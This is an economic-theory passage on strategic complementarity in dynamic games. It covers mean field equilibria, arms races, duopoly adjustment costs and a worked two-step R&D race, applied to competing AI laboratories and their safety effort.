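The requirement that players benefit from one another's progress disappears when there are so many players that no individual has a noticeable effect on the others. Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, assume that each player takes the distribution of everyone else's states as fixed. In a mean field equilibrium, each player's rule is optimal given that distribution, and the same distribution results when all players follow their rules.

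A player's payoff then only needs to rise with its own state, and may fall when others move ahead. The player's gain from raising its state or action must still grow as others advance, and their advance must not hold back its own. Under these conditions, Adlakha and Johari find a largest and a smallest equilibrium among those in which actions rise with a player's own state. Players reach these two equilibria by a simple form of learning if they all start from the highest or the lowest state and always assume that the current distribution will last.

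A mean field model would suit a crowded industry better than a contest between two leading laboratories. It assumes that nobody expects to change a rival's later effort by getting ahead, so it omits the strategic effect at issue in a small race. Also, not every mean field equilibrium approximates what a small group would do. *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (2026) points out that some of these equilibria are not the limit of any sequence of equilibria with finitely many players.

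Adlakha and Johari also show how easily the condition on transitions fails. Suppose that progress follows the simple rule

next state = Ax + Ba + noise,

where x is the player's state, a is its effort, and A and B are positive numbers. If φ is the value of the next state, the cross-derivative of φ(Ax + Ba) in x and a is ABφ″. This is non-negative only where φ is convex. But the theorems require increasing differences for every increasing function, including concave ones, so even this ordinary law of motion violates the condition. Curtat's condition on transitions has the same difficulty.

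Their remedy is to let the player choose a target h = Ax + Ba instead of effort. If the payoff from the state is separate from the cost of effort, and that cost is convex, then raising the target adds less to the cost when the state is higher. The complementarity conditions can then hold in terms of targets. But a rising target does not imply rising effort. With A = B = 1, a player that aims for 3 from state 2 and for 3.5 from state 3 raises its target while cutting its effort from 1 to 0.5. We therefore may not be able to infer how hard a laboratory works from a theorem about targets.

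### Why a race has no common order

Curtat, Amir, and Watanabe and Yamashita all assume that the players agree on which states are better. This assumption fails in a race, because one player's progress harms the other. Reversing the order of the states only changes which player's value falls as the state rises.

No other ordering of the states solves this problem. Whenever player 2 advances, player 2 prefers the new state and player 1 prefers the old one, so an order in which both players' values increase cannot rank either state above the other.

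If player 1 is idle and player 2 works harder, the later state becomes more likely and the earlier one less likely. The probability of ending up at least as high as the earlier state therefore falls, while the probability of ending up at least as high as the later state rises. So the transition is neither increasing nor decreasing in player 2's effort. This remains true if restraint is called the "higher" action, because that only swaps which probability rises and which falls.

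Lee and Wilde's one-step race has this problem. Its three states are that the race is running, player 1 has won, or player 2 has won. Each player prefers winning to racing and racing to losing, so the two players rank the states in opposite orders. The race therefore violates Curtat's conditions, yet best responses rise throughout.

Failing the conditions is therefore not evidence that efforts are substitutes. In Lee and Wilde's race, efforts are complements because a faster rival lowers the value of staying in the race. In Curtat's games, a more active rival improves a player's future prospects and makes the player's own action more productive. Curtat's theorem extends this second mechanism to long games but doesn't cover the one in Lee and Wilde's race.

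Alternatively, each player could have its own order, which ranks states higher when the player has made more progress and lower when its rival has. If each player's effort rose along its own order, it would work harder the further ahead it was. But a rival's advance would then lower the player's later effort, which is intertemporal substitutability. Effort may not follow even this pattern, because in a two-step race a rival's advance can raise a player's effort from one position and lower it from another.

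The race also fails the weaker conditions of Balbus and colleagues. These do not require values to rise with the state, but they do require every player's action to help keep the game out of a state that is worst for all. A winner-take-all race has no such state, because the worst outcome for one player is the best for the other.

### Does safety effort fit better?

Two laboratories that compete in everything else may still both prefer a working safeguard to a broken one and want to avoid a catastrophe. If so, they agree on which states are better, and more care by either one makes those states more likely. Whether their levels of care are complements depends on how the safeguards combine.

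Suppose care reduces a laboratory's chance of a serious failure from 0.2 to 0.1, and failures at the two laboratories are independent. If a failure at either one causes a disaster, care lowers the risk of disaster by 0.08 when the rival is careless and by 0.09 when the rival is careful. The levels of care are complements, because care is worth more when the other laboratory is unlikely to fail. If a disaster requires both to fail, care lowers the risk by 0.02 when the rival is careless and by 0.01 when the rival is careful, so the levels of care are substitutes.

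Adlakha and Johari analyse a case of the first kind. Each computer in a large network can be breached through its own weakness or through contact with another computer. Its security level rises with investment and falls without it. A secure computer gains more from further protection when the others are secure too, so the conditions hold once the players choose target security levels instead of investments.

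The public-good example of Balbus and colleagues fits the case of substitutes better. Each player divides its income between private consumption and a contribution to a shared good, and larger contributions reduce the chance that the good fails in future. A player can free-ride on the others, so contributions lack increasing differences within a period. If the players are identical and payoffs are suitably concave, the method still yields a greatest and a least symmetric equilibrium, because more valuable prospects raise everyone's contribution in both. But we can infer little from this about what happens when only one laboratory cuts back, since the other may well contribute more in response.

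So far, care has cost only money. Often it also takes time, so a laboratory that tests its systems for longer may fall behind. To see the effect within a single period, suppose that the winner of a contest receives 10 unless a catastrophe destroys the prize. Equally careful laboratories each win with probability 0.5. If only one is careful, it wins with probability 0.3. The table shows how much a laboratory gains by being careful, for three effects of care on the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

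| Chance of avoiding catastrophe if 0, 1 or 2 are careful | Care costs no ground: careless rival / careful rival | Care costs ground: careless rival / careful rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.5 / 1.5 | −0.7 / 0.3 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 1.0 / 1.0 | −0.4 / −0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 1.5 / 0.5 | −0.1 / −1.1 |

Losing ground reduces the gain from care by 1.2 in the top row and by 1.4 and 1.6 in the other rows, whether or not the rival is careful. This makes care less attractive but doesn't change whether the rivals' choices are complements or substitutes. This exact result depends on care shifting the odds by the same amount whatever the rival does. The rival's care is still a benefit in every row, so spillovers between actions remain positive.

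A difficulty arises when the progress a laboratory loses by taking care carries over to the next period. The state must then include each laboratory's progress as well as the level of safety, and the laboratories no longer agree on which states are better. If laboratory 2 takes care while laboratory 1 does not, both gain from the added safety, but laboratory 1 also gains from its new lead, while laboratory 2 is now behind. Recording delay instead of progress makes every component of the state rise with care, but each laboratory's value then falls with its own delay.

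Curtat's conditions can therefore suit a series of separate contests in which only safety knowledge accumulates, such as successive product releases where the laboratories start level each time. Ground lost by taking care then affects only the current period's payoff, and both laboratories still prefer states with more safety knowledge. But if a month spent on testing also leaves a laboratory a month behind in later rounds, the laboratories no longer rank states in the same order, even if care by one still encourages care by the other within a period.

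## Fixed plans and responsive rivals: how adjustment costs reverse the sign

The theorems for Markov equilibria do not cover a race, because the rivals rank its states in opposite orders. This problem does not arise if each player fixes its whole plan at the start. The race is then a one-shot game between open-loop plans, which can be supermodular even when the players harm one another. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) analysed an arms race this way in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*.

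### An arms race with fixed plans

In the one-period version, country 1 chooses a stock of arms x₁, country 2 chooses x₂, and country 1's payoff is B(x₁ − x₂) − C(x₁), where B is the benefit of a lead in arms and C is the cost of the stock. Milgrom and Roberts assume that B is concave, so an extra weapon is worth less to a country that is further ahead. The cross-derivative of the payoff in the two stocks is −B″(x₁ − x₂), which is never negative. When country 2 arms, country 1's lead shrinks and another weapon becomes more valuable to country 1.

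In the multi-period version, a share δ of the stock wears out each year and country 1 adds new investment I₁(t):

x₁(t) = (1 − δ)x₁(t − 1) + I₁(t).

Country 1 maximises the discounted sum

Σ ρᵗ [B(x₁(t) − x₂(t)) − C(I₁(t))],

where ρ is the weight on a payoff one year later. Country 2 does the same with the roles reversed. Both start without arms and face a limit on investment in any one year. B now rises with the lead, and C is increasing and convex, so a country that builds quickly pays more for each extra weapon.

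In the symmetric equilibrium, investment is the same every year and satisfies

C′(I*) = B′(0) / [1 − ρ(1 − δ)].

The left side is the cost of one more weapon. On the right, B′(0) is what that weapon adds in its first year, when the two countries are level. A year later, a fraction 1 − δ of the weapon remains, with weight ρ, and so on for later years. These contributions add up to the expression shown. If B′(0) = 1, C(I) = I²/2, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, each country invests 5.26 a year and its stock grows toward 52.6. Since the stocks are always equal, neither country gains a lead from this spending.

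Milgrom and Roberts show that there is only one symmetric equilibrium. Because the game is supermodular, it is therefore also dominance solvable.

### Stocks and yearly investments

The game is supermodular if a strategy is written as a list of stocks, one for each year, but not if it is written as a list of yearly investments. Both lists describe the same plan and differ only in which plans they rank as "higher". The table gives the signs of the cross-derivatives of country 1's payoff.

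| Pair of variables | Strategies as stocks | Strategies as investments |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1's own choices in two different years | ρᵗ(1 − δ)C″ for years t − 1 and t, otherwise zero: never negative | A weighted sum of B″ over later years: never positive |
| One choice by each country | −ρᵗB″ in the same year, otherwise zero: never negative | A weighted sum of −B″ over later years: never negative |

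With convex costs, raising this year's stock costs less if last year's was higher, as with Adlakha and Johari's targets. A country's own stocks in neighbouring years therefore reinforce each other, but its investments do not, because weapons bought last year are still there this year and reduce the value of buying more.

The condition on own choices matters because a plan has many parts. Camacho, Saglam and Turan (2013) explain in *Strategic interaction and dynamics under endogenous time preference* that this condition ensures all parts of a player's best response move together.

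A two-year race without discounting or depreciation shows the difference. Let B(z) = 5z − z²/2, where z is a country's lead, and let C(I) = I²/2. In equilibrium, each country invests 10 in the first year and 5 in the second. The table shows country 1's best plan if country 2 is committed to a different plan.

| Country 2's plan | Its investments | Its stocks | Country 1's best investments | Country 1's best stocks |
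|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 10, 5 | 10, 15 | 10, 5 | 10, 15 |
| Lasting cut | 5, 5 | 5, 10 | 7, 4 | 7, 11 |
| Delay | 5, 10 | 5, 15 | 8, 6 | 8, 14 |

If country 2 delays part of its programme, country 1 holds fewer arms in both years, as the theory predicts, but invests more in the second year than it otherwise would have. Someone who looked only at second-year budgets might conclude that the delay had provoked a build-up.

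Yearly investments are still complements in this example, because country 1's best investment in each year rises with country 2's investment in either year. But a delay lowers investment in one year and raises it in another, so the delayed plan can't be ranked against the original by yearly investment. It is clearly lower when plans are ordered by stocks.

Country 1 knows country 2's entire plan in all these comparisons. If country 2 unexpectedly stopped building halfway through, country 1 would carry on. We can therefore use complementarity between open-loop plans to predict how a country would prepare for a rival it expected to hold back, for instance because of a binding treaty, but not how it would react to restraint it observed along the way. Camacho and colleagues defend open-loop plans for situations where players cannot observe each other's actions or the state.

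### Letting the countries watch each other

*Perfect equilibrium in a model of competitive arms accumulation* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 1987) solves a similar arms race in continuous time, both for countries that follow fixed plans and for countries that respond to each other's current weapons stocks. Each government weighs arms against consumption and leisure, and its security depends on the difference between the two stocks. If the governments cooperated, they would stop investing in weapons and let their existing ones wear out.

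To see what responsiveness changes, suppose that a lead of z is worth z − 0.05z² a year, that investing at rate I costs I²/2, and that the discount and depreciation rates are both 0.1. Under fixed plans, each country eventually invests 5 a year and holds a stock of 50. In the Markov perfect equilibrium, country 1 follows the rule

I₁ = 2.95 + 0.139(x₂ − x₁),

and each country eventually holds 29.5.

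Each country invests more when its rival's stock is larger. This intertemporal complementarity leads to fewer arms, because a country that buys another weapon expects its rival to buy more later, which removes part of the lead. The purchase is therefore worth less than it would be against a rival with a fixed plan. In the published version (1990), van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw report that both countries are also better off.

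Under this rule, complementarity spreads some of one country's restraint to the other, but a single act of disarmament has no permanent effect on either stock. Suppose country 1 scraps ten weapons when both stocks are at 29.5. Country 2 immediately cuts its investment from 2.95 to 1.55, while country 1 raises its own to 4.34 because it is behind. Country 2's stock is down by 2.3 at its lowest point, about five years later, and both stocks then return to 29.5.

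If the benefit of a lead is linear, another weapon is worth the same however many the rival has. The countries then have no reason to respond to each other, so the two equilibria coincide. They also coincide in Reinganum's race, but for a different reason.

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw conclude that governments should encourage countries to monitor each other's weapons, but that advice depends on how each country responds to its rival's stock. Reynolds (1987), in *Capacity Investment, Preemption and Commitment in an Infinite Horizon Model*, found that two firms building productive capacity respond in the opposite way, with each investing less when its rival has more capacity. Both firms therefore build early to discourage each other and end up with more capacity than they would under fixed plans.

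### A rule for the direction

*Strategic incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Jun and Vives, 2004) gives a general rule for such comparisons. Two firms compete over an infinite horizon and discount profits at rate r. Firm i chooses how fast to change a variable yᵢ, which may be its price or its output. Its revenue Rᵢ, net of production costs, depends on both firms' variables. Changing output or prices also costs money, and the cost rises more than proportionally with the speed of change.

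Under open-loop plans, the firms can come to rest only at an equilibrium of the static game, in which they choose y₁ and y₂ once and adjustment is free. If a firm at rest could raise its revenue by moving in either direction, it would do so, because a sufficiently slow change from rest costs almost nothing.

A firm with a Markov rival also considers how the rival will react. Let γ be the effect of a one-unit rise in firm i's variable on the speed at which firm j changes its own. Let β be the corresponding effect of firm j's own variable, which must be negative for the steady state to be stable. At a symmetric steady state,

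∂Rᵢ/∂yᵢ + (∂Rᵢ/∂yⱼ) · γ/(r − β) = 0.

Suppose that firm i raises its variable by one unit and keeps it there. Firm j's variable starts to move at speed γ and gradually settles at a new level. The fraction γ/(r − β) is the average change in firm j's variable over time, with less weight on later dates. Multiplying this average by ∂Rᵢ/∂yⱼ gives the resulting gain or loss to firm i.

Write y* for the Markov steady state and yᴺ for the static equilibrium. Jun and Vives prove that

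sign(y* − yᴺ) = sign[(∂Rᵢ/∂yⱼ) · γ],

provided that the static equilibrium is unique and the steady state is symmetric and locally stable, with some technical conditions. A positive γ is intertemporal complementarity and a negative one is intertemporal substitutability. The table shows what the rule implies in each case.

| Effect of one player's rise on the other | Rival responds by raising its variable | Rival responds by lowering its variable |
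|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Steady state below the fixed-plan level, as with arms | Steady state above it, as with capacity |
| Helpful | Steady state above the fixed-plan level | Steady state below it |

In the arms race and the capacity race, stocks also wear out, so the fixed-plan steady state is not simply a static equilibrium. *Markov interactions in a class of dynamic games* (Figuières, 2004) covers both races in a model with depreciation, quadratic payoffs and identical players. In this model, complementarity between a player's investment and its rival's stock softens long-run competition, and substitutability intensifies it. Figuières also shows that one can tell from the payoffs which one applies, without solving for the equilibrium.

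The same class includes contributors to a public good. Each player benefits from the other's contributions, so if each contributes less when the other has contributed more, the rule implies lower contributions than under fixed plans. Each player holds back partly to make the other contribute more.

### Where the adjustment cost falls

The rule leaves open what determines the sign of γ. Jun and Vives answer this for a model with quadratic revenue and adjustment costs, in which each firm's strategy is a linear function of the two state variables. They consider both price and quantity competition, and let either prices or output be costly to change.

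| Firms choose | Costly to change | Relation in the static game | Relation over time | Steady state compared with the static equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Output | Substitutes | Substitutes | Higher output |
| Prices | Prices | Complements | Complements | Higher prices |
| Prices | Output | Complements | Substitutes | Lower prices |
| Quantities | Prices | Substitutes | Complements | Lower output |

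Adjustment costs therefore reverse the sign only when firms choose one variable and changing the other is costly. If the costs fall on the variable that firms choose, the static relation survives. In this model, costly output changes always make the market more competitive than the static game, and costly price changes always make it less competitive.

*Dynamic Price Competition with Price Adjustment Costs and Product Differentiation* (Vernasca, 2003) finds the same result for prices that are costly to change, using a different model with discrete periods and firms at different locations. Steady-state prices are higher than in the static equilibrium, even though firms pay no adjustment costs once prices have settled.

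The reversal also separates contemporaneous from intertemporal complementarity, although the two hold or fail together when each firm's adjustment cost depends only on its own variable. In that case, a firm changes its variable until the marginal cost of doing so equals ∂Vᵢ/∂yᵢ, where Vᵢ is its value function. Differentiating this condition with respect to yⱼ shows that γ has the same sign as ∂²Vᵢ/∂yᵢ∂yⱼ.

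With price competition and costly output, the link breaks because a firm's output depends on both prices. The response γ now has the sign of

b · ∂²Vᵢ/∂yᵢ∂yⱼ + c · ∂²Vⱼ/∂yⱼ²,

where b measures how strongly demand for a firm's product responds to its own price and c how strongly it responds to the rival's. The first term is positive, so there is still contemporaneous complementarity. But the second term is negative, and Jun and Vives show that it is always larger in size. A higher price can therefore be worth more to a firm when its rival's price is high, while a high price today still leads the rival to cut its price later.

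### How a price cut softens a rival

We can follow the mechanism step by step in a version with only two periods. Let firm 1's demand be

x₁ = 10 − 2p₁ + p₂,

and let firm 2's be the same with the prices exchanged. Production itself costs nothing, but changing output between periods costs half the square of the change. Firms must serve all the customers who come at the prices they set, and they cannot hold stocks of goods.

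In the static game, each firm charges 3.33 and sells 6.67. If firm 1 cuts its first-period price to 2.83 while firm 2 keeps its price at 3.33, firm 1's output rises to 7.67 and firm 2's falls to 6.17.

In the second period, firm i's best price is

pᵢ = (30 + 3pⱼ − 2Xᵢ)/8,

where Xᵢ is its output in the first period. A firm that sold little in the first period charges more in the second, because a low price would bring in more customers and force it to expand quickly at high cost. In equilibrium, firm 2 now charges 3.37 instead of 3.33, and firm 1 charges 3.10. Firm 1's price cut has therefore made firm 2 slightly less aggressive.

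Firm 2 has shrunk, so expanding is more expensive for it, which raises its price by 0.145. Firm 1 has grown and therefore prices more aggressively, which lowers firm 2's price by 0.109. The net increase is 0.036. The first effect, which acts directly on the rival, is also the larger one in the infinite-horizon model.

Stage complementarity holds throughout. In the second-period formula, a firm's best price rises by 0.375 for each unit increase in the rival's current price, compared with 0.25 in the static game. However, the effect of today's price on tomorrow's has the opposite sign.

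At the static equilibrium, a small price cut barely affects a firm's current profit, but it brings a gain later if it makes the rival compete less aggressively. Both firms therefore have an incentive to cut. When both do, neither shrinks the other, and both end up with lower prices. Jun and Vives compare this outcome to "Stackelberg warfare", named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described markets in which two firms both try to be the leader. Under fixed plans, neither firm would have this reason to cut, because its price cut would not change the rival's later prices.

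### The size of the effect

In the infinite-horizon model with demand a − bpᵢ + cpⱼ, the steady-state price is

p* = a / [2b − c(1 − γ/(β − r))].

The static price is a/(2b − c). When output is costly to change, β and γ are both negative, so the ratio γ/(β − r) is positive and lowers the price. With a = 10, b = 2 and c = 1, as in the two-period example, the ratio cannot exceed about 0.15, so the price falls by at most 4.7%, from 3.33 to 3.18.

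The reduction is larger when the products are closer substitutes, because a price cut then takes more customers from the rival. Jun and Vives calculate that it is at most 0.13% when c is 10% of b, but almost 36% when c is 95% of b.

The effect is weaker when output is very costly to change, even though high adjustment costs make a firm's current size a firmer commitment. With a discount rate of 0.1, the price in the example is about 3.23 if changing output at speed v costs 33v² per unit of time, and about 3.30 if it costs ten times as much. High costs make it expensive for the rival to change its price, so a firm gains less from trying to influence it.

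As the adjustment cost approaches zero, the price does not return to the static level. Each firm responds faster to its rival's price but also corrects its own price faster, and the ratio of the two responses approaches a positive number. Even a very small adjustment cost can therefore have a noticeable effect on the price. At a cost of exactly zero, this linear equilibrium no longer exists, and in another equilibrium firms jump straight to the static price. With a small positive cost, the price does approach the static level if the firms care very little about the future.

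### Unequal costs

The reversal also depends on the firms having similar adjustment costs. Suppose that in the two-period example firm 2 can change its output for free, while firm 1's adjustment costs stay the same. Being small then no longer makes firm 2 charge more. If firm 1 raises its first-period price by 0.5, its output falls, expansion becomes more expensive for it, and it charges 3.61 in the second period. Firm 2 now responds with restraint too, raising its own second-period price to 3.40.

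In this example, firm 2's later price rises with firm 1's earlier price whenever firm 1's adjustment cost is more than twice firm 2's. Firm 1's later price still falls as firm 2's earlier price rises, because the higher price sends customers to firm 1 and makes it larger. Prices may therefore be strategic complements for one firm and substitutes for the other. Jun and Vives also find that complementarity can return when costs are sufficiently unequal, and give the same explanation.

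For the infinite horizon, Jun and Vives also consider only strategies that are linear in the state, and they do not rule out other equilibria. One argument for the linear strategies is that they are the limit of the strategies firms would use in finite games as the horizon lengthens. Jun and Vives rely on simulations, not a proof, for the claim that responsive firms charge less than firms with fixed plans at every date, not only in the steady state.

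### From duopolies to races for capacity

Reynolds's model is the closest of these to a race for capacity, such as one between AI firms that commit to buying large amounts of computing power. A firm that can see its rival's capacity, and expects to change its own only slowly, has a reason to build early, because holding back would give the rival a reason to build more. A firm that makes its capacity visible may therefore intensify the race, whereas visibility calms the arms race in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model. The effects differ because a larger rival makes further capacity more valuable in a contest for military security, where there is a gap to close, but usually less valuable in a market, where fewer customers are left to serve.

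The reversal in price competition is harder to apply to technology races because it requires a player's action to shrink its rival immediately, as a price cut does by drawing customers away. A laboratory that works harder on its own research does not usually shrink another laboratory. It might if both depend on the same limited supply of researchers or chips, because each hire or purchase then makes it more expensive for the other to expand. Jun and Vives point out that a learning curve has a similar effect, since a firm that takes sales from its rival also deprives it of experience.

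In Figuières's model, players can also disinvest as easily as they invest. A firm that has built a specialised plant cannot recover its money so easily, so building early is probably a stronger commitment than the model implies.

These games also lack a finish line. In Jun and Vives's model, the firm that is larger at the start prices less aggressively, and the two firms gradually become equal. Nothing irreversible happens while one of them is ahead. In a race for a prize, a temporary lead can decide who wins, and the players never settle into a steady state.

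Linear strategies also require the coefficient γ to be the same in every state, so a firm responds to its rival in the same direction whether it is ahead or behind. In a race with several steps, the direction can depend on the firms' positions.

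## A two-step race worked out in numbers

The shortest race in which one laboratory can be ahead of another has two steps. Suppose two laboratories compete as in Lee and Wilde's race, with the same prize V = 10, discount rate r = 1 and running cost h², but each must now complete two equally hard steps to win. The first step earns nothing by itself, and each laboratory sees immediately when the other completes it. These numbers keep the arithmetic short and do not come from any real industry, and some of the results would change with other numbers.

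A pair such as (2, 1) gives the number of steps a laboratory has left, then the number its rival has left. A laboratory can be level with its rival at the start (2, 2), trailing (2, 1), leading (1, 2), or level with one step left (1, 1).

### Solving backward

The value equation for a single stage, rW = h(A − W) + H(B − W) − h², applies in each position. As before, W is the laboratory's value now, A and B are its values after its own and its rival's next success, and H is the rival's effort. The best effort is again half the gain from the next success, h = (A − W)/2, so the value equation shortens to

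rW = h² + H(B − W).

When both laboratories have one step left, A is the prize and B is zero. This is the one-shot race, in which each laboratory chooses 3.59 and has a value of 2.81.

One position earlier, one laboratory leads and the other trails. The leader wins 10 if it succeeds next and falls back to 2.81 if the rival catches up. The trailing laboratory gains a position worth 2.81 if it succeeds and gets nothing if the leader does. With subscripts L and T for the two laboratories,

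W_L = h_L² + h_T(2.81 − W_L), where h_L = (10 − W_L)/2,

W_T = h_T² − h_L·W_T, where h_T = (2.81 − W_T)/2.

In the solution, the leader exerts an effort of 2.65 and the trailing laboratory 1.21, with values of 4.71 and 0.40 respectively. These values become A and B for two laboratories that are level at the start. Setting H = h then gives 3h² − 2.31h − 4.71 = 0, so each starts with an effort of 1.70.

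| Position (own steps left, rival's) | Value after own success, A | Value after rival's success, B | Value now, W | Effort, h | Slope of best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start (2, 2) | 4.71 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 1.70 | 0.10 |
| Trailing (2, 1) | 2.81 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.21 | 0.04 |
| Leading (1, 2) | 10 | 2.81 | 4.71 | 2.65 | 0.20 |
| Level at the end (1, 1) | 10 | 0 | 2.81 | 3.59 | 0.17 |

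### Complements in every position, but not across positions

The last column shows how much a laboratory's best effort rises per unit of extra effort by its rival, with A and B held fixed. It comes from differentiating the first-order condition, which gives

slope = (W − B) / [2(r + h + H)].

W exceeds B in all four rows, so the slope is always positive and stage complementarity holds throughout the race. Complementarity is weakest for the trailing laboratory, which has little left to lose because its position is worth only 0.40.

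A rival's advance can raise or lower a laboratory's effort, depending on how many steps the laboratory has left. When the rival completes its first step, a laboratory with two steps left cuts its effort from 1.70 to 1.21, while a laboratory with one step left raises its effort from 2.65 to 3.59. Effort is therefore not monotone in the rival's progress, and measuring that progress in reverse would not change this, because both changes would switch sign.

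A rival's advance affects the laboratory's effort in two ways. The stage effect is the laboratory's response to the rival's new pace, with A and B held at their old values. The continuation effect is the further change in effort once A and B take their new values.

Suppose two laboratories each have two steps left and one completes a step. The leader's effort rises from 1.70 to 2.65, which alone would raise the other laboratory's effort from 1.70 to 1.78. But completing a step would now only draw the trailing laboratory level, a position worth 2.81, instead of giving it a lead worth 4.71. This continuation effect reduces its effort to 1.21.

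When the laboratory has one step left, both effects raise its effort. The rival's effort rises from 1.21 to 3.59, which raises the laboratory's from 2.65 to 2.95. The rival's next success would also now end the race rather than tie it, which raises the laboratory's effort further, to 3.59.

Effort is half the gain from the next success, so the same figures show where contemporaneous complementarity fails. A laboratory's first step is worth 3.39 if the rival has two steps left and 2.41 if the rival has one left. The second step, which wins the prize, is worth 5.29 if the rival has two steps left and 7.19 if it has one left. A laboratory's progress and its rival's are therefore substitutes in the value of the first step and complements in the value of the second.

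The example also applies to a laboratory that pauses while an evenly placed rival keeps working. If the rival completes its first step during the pause, it raises its effort from 1.70 to 2.65. The paused laboratory then resumes at an effort of 1.21 instead of 1.70. Both changes make it less likely to catch up.

### Which features are general

Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, analysed a two-stage race between two firms and found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder if the follower catches up. The working-paper version, Grossman and Shapiro (1985), contains the proofs. Like the example, the model adds one step to Lee and Wilde's race, but it allows any convex cost of effort and includes a fixed running cost, which a firm can avoid by dropping out.

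Much of the example's pattern holds throughout this wider class. Best responses slope upward in every position, for the reason given by the slope formula. Effort is higher when both firms are on the last step than when both are on the first. When the follower catches up, both firms increase their effort because the former leader now has more to lose and the former follower has more to win, and each then responds to the other's increase.

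It is harder to predict how the first breakthrough changes the effort of the firm that makes it. Grossman and Shapiro distinguish two opposing effects. The follower may slow down, which lets the leader ease off ("diminished rivalry"). But the leader is also closer to the prize, which makes it work harder if it discounts the future ("pure progress"). In the example, a laboratory with no rival would raise its effort from 1.52 on the first step to 2.32 on the second. Pure progress outweighs diminished rivalry here, so the laboratory that pulls ahead speeds up.

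The firm left behind faces the stage and continuation effects described above. Its reward for the next success has shrunk, but its rival may now be faster. To see which effect is usually larger, Grossman and Shapiro simulated the race with prizes from 20 to 500, fixed costs from 10 to 200, discount rates from 0 to 100, and costs that rise with effort raised to a power between 1.5 and 8. The follower never sped up in their simulations. The leader usually sped up if the follower stayed in the race, with exceptions when the power was small.

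In theory, however, a follower can speed up. Grossman and Shapiro construct a race without discounting in which firms have only two speeds. Suppose the slow speed gives a success rate of 1 at no cost, the fast speed gives a rate of 2 at a cost of 1 per unit of time, and the prize is 3.7. Going fast is then worthwhile if the next success brings a gain of more than 1.

If both firms start slowly, taking the lead brings a gain of 0.93, so neither wants to speed up. After the first breakthrough, the leader gains 1.30 from winning and goes fast. The follower would gain only 0.80 from drawing level with a slow leader but gains 1.05 from drawing level with a fast one, so it goes fast too. In this case, the stage effect is larger than the continuation effect.

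There is a second equilibrium in which both firms go fast from the beginning, although Grossman and Shapiro describe the slow one as unique. If the rival starts fast, a firm's value at the start is 1.23 if it goes fast too and 1.17 if it goes slowly. The follower speeds up after the breakthrough only in the slow equilibrium.

If each laboratory paid a fixed cost of about 1.7 per unit of time to stay active, in addition to h², the trailing laboratory would drop out. Without that cost, some effort is always worthwhile, and the trailing laboratory still wins about 16% of the time.

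### One laboratory holds back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that one obstacle to slowing AI development is that each firm may expect that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. The two-step race shows when a rival would do so, at least if both sides care only about the prize.

Suppose laboratory 1 adopts a testing regime that doubles its cost of effort from h² to 2h² for the whole race, and laboratory 2 knows this. Laboratory 1's best effort is then a quarter of the gain from its next success instead of half. This effort falls from 1.70 to 0.73 when the laboratories are level at the start, from 2.65 to 1.65 when laboratory 1 leads, from 1.21 to 0.45 when it trails, and from 3.59 to 2.02 when they are level at the end.

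The table shows how laboratory 2 reacts to laboratory 1's slower pace. The third column gives only the stage effect, which is laboratory 2's response with its own continuation values held fixed. The fourth column adds the continuation effect and gives laboratory 2's effort in the new equilibrium.

| Laboratory 2's position | Original effort | Response to slower pace alone | New equilibrium | Effort if laboratory 1 were idle throughout |
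|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.52 |
| Trailing | 1.21 | 1.15 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| Leading | 2.65 | 2.47 | 2.43 | 2.32 |
| Level at the end | 3.59 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 2.32 |

Laboratory 2 slows down in three positions and speeds up in one. When the two laboratories are level at the end, only the stage effect operates, because neither the prize nor the loser's payoff has changed. When laboratory 2 leads, the continuation effect slows it further. If laboratory 1 catches up, laboratory 2's position is now worth 3.50 instead of 2.81, so it has less reason to hurry.

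When laboratory 2 trails, the leader's slower pace alone would reduce laboratory 2's effort from 1.21 to 1.15. But laboratory 1 will also be slow on the last step, which raises the value of drawing level from 2.81 to 3.50 and laboratory 2's effort to 1.39. Applying the larger reward first raises effort from 1.21 to 1.46, and the slower pace then lowers it to 1.39. The stage effect is therefore negative and the continuation effect positive in either order.

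When the two laboratories are level at the start, the same two effects nearly cancel. Laboratory 2 has more to gain from taking the lead, which would now be worth 5.15 instead of 4.71. But falling behind would now do it less harm, and its rival is slower. The net result is a small fall, from 1.70 to 1.64.

The last column helps explain why the signs differ. If laboratory 1 did nothing, laboratory 2 would choose 1.52 with two steps left and 2.32 with one left, wherever laboratory 1 stood. Doubling laboratory 1's cost moves laboratory 2 part of the way toward these values in every row. A trailing laboratory speeds up because a strong leader had discouraged it, and the others slow down because a strong rival had pushed them to go faster.

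Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002), in *Optimal Rules for Patent Races*, found the same limit in longer races between firms with unequal costs. They computed equilibria in which one firm's cost was up to 20 times the other's. As the cost ratio grows, the higher-cost firm's investment goes to zero and the lower-cost firm proceeds as a monopolist.

The trailing laboratory's reaction depends on how long it expects the restraint to last. If laboratory 1's cost doubles only while it is ahead, drawing level is still worth 2.81 to laboratory 2, which reduces its effort slightly, from 1.21 to 1.15. A leader committed to holding back until the end instead encourages its pursuer to catch up.

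Over the whole race, laboratory 2's reactions add a little to the slowdown. The average time until somebody wins rises from 0.60 to 0.81, compared with 0.78 if laboratory 2 kept its original effort in every position. Its extra effort when trailing has limited influence because laboratory 1 now completes the first step first in only about 31% of races. The delay also reduces laboratory 1's chance of winning from 50% to 26%.

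### What depends on the numbers

With a cost of h² and no fixed cost, the pattern of efforts depends only on the ratio of V to r. A prize of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1 would make every effort one tenth as large. Changing the ratio is therefore a simple way to test the results.

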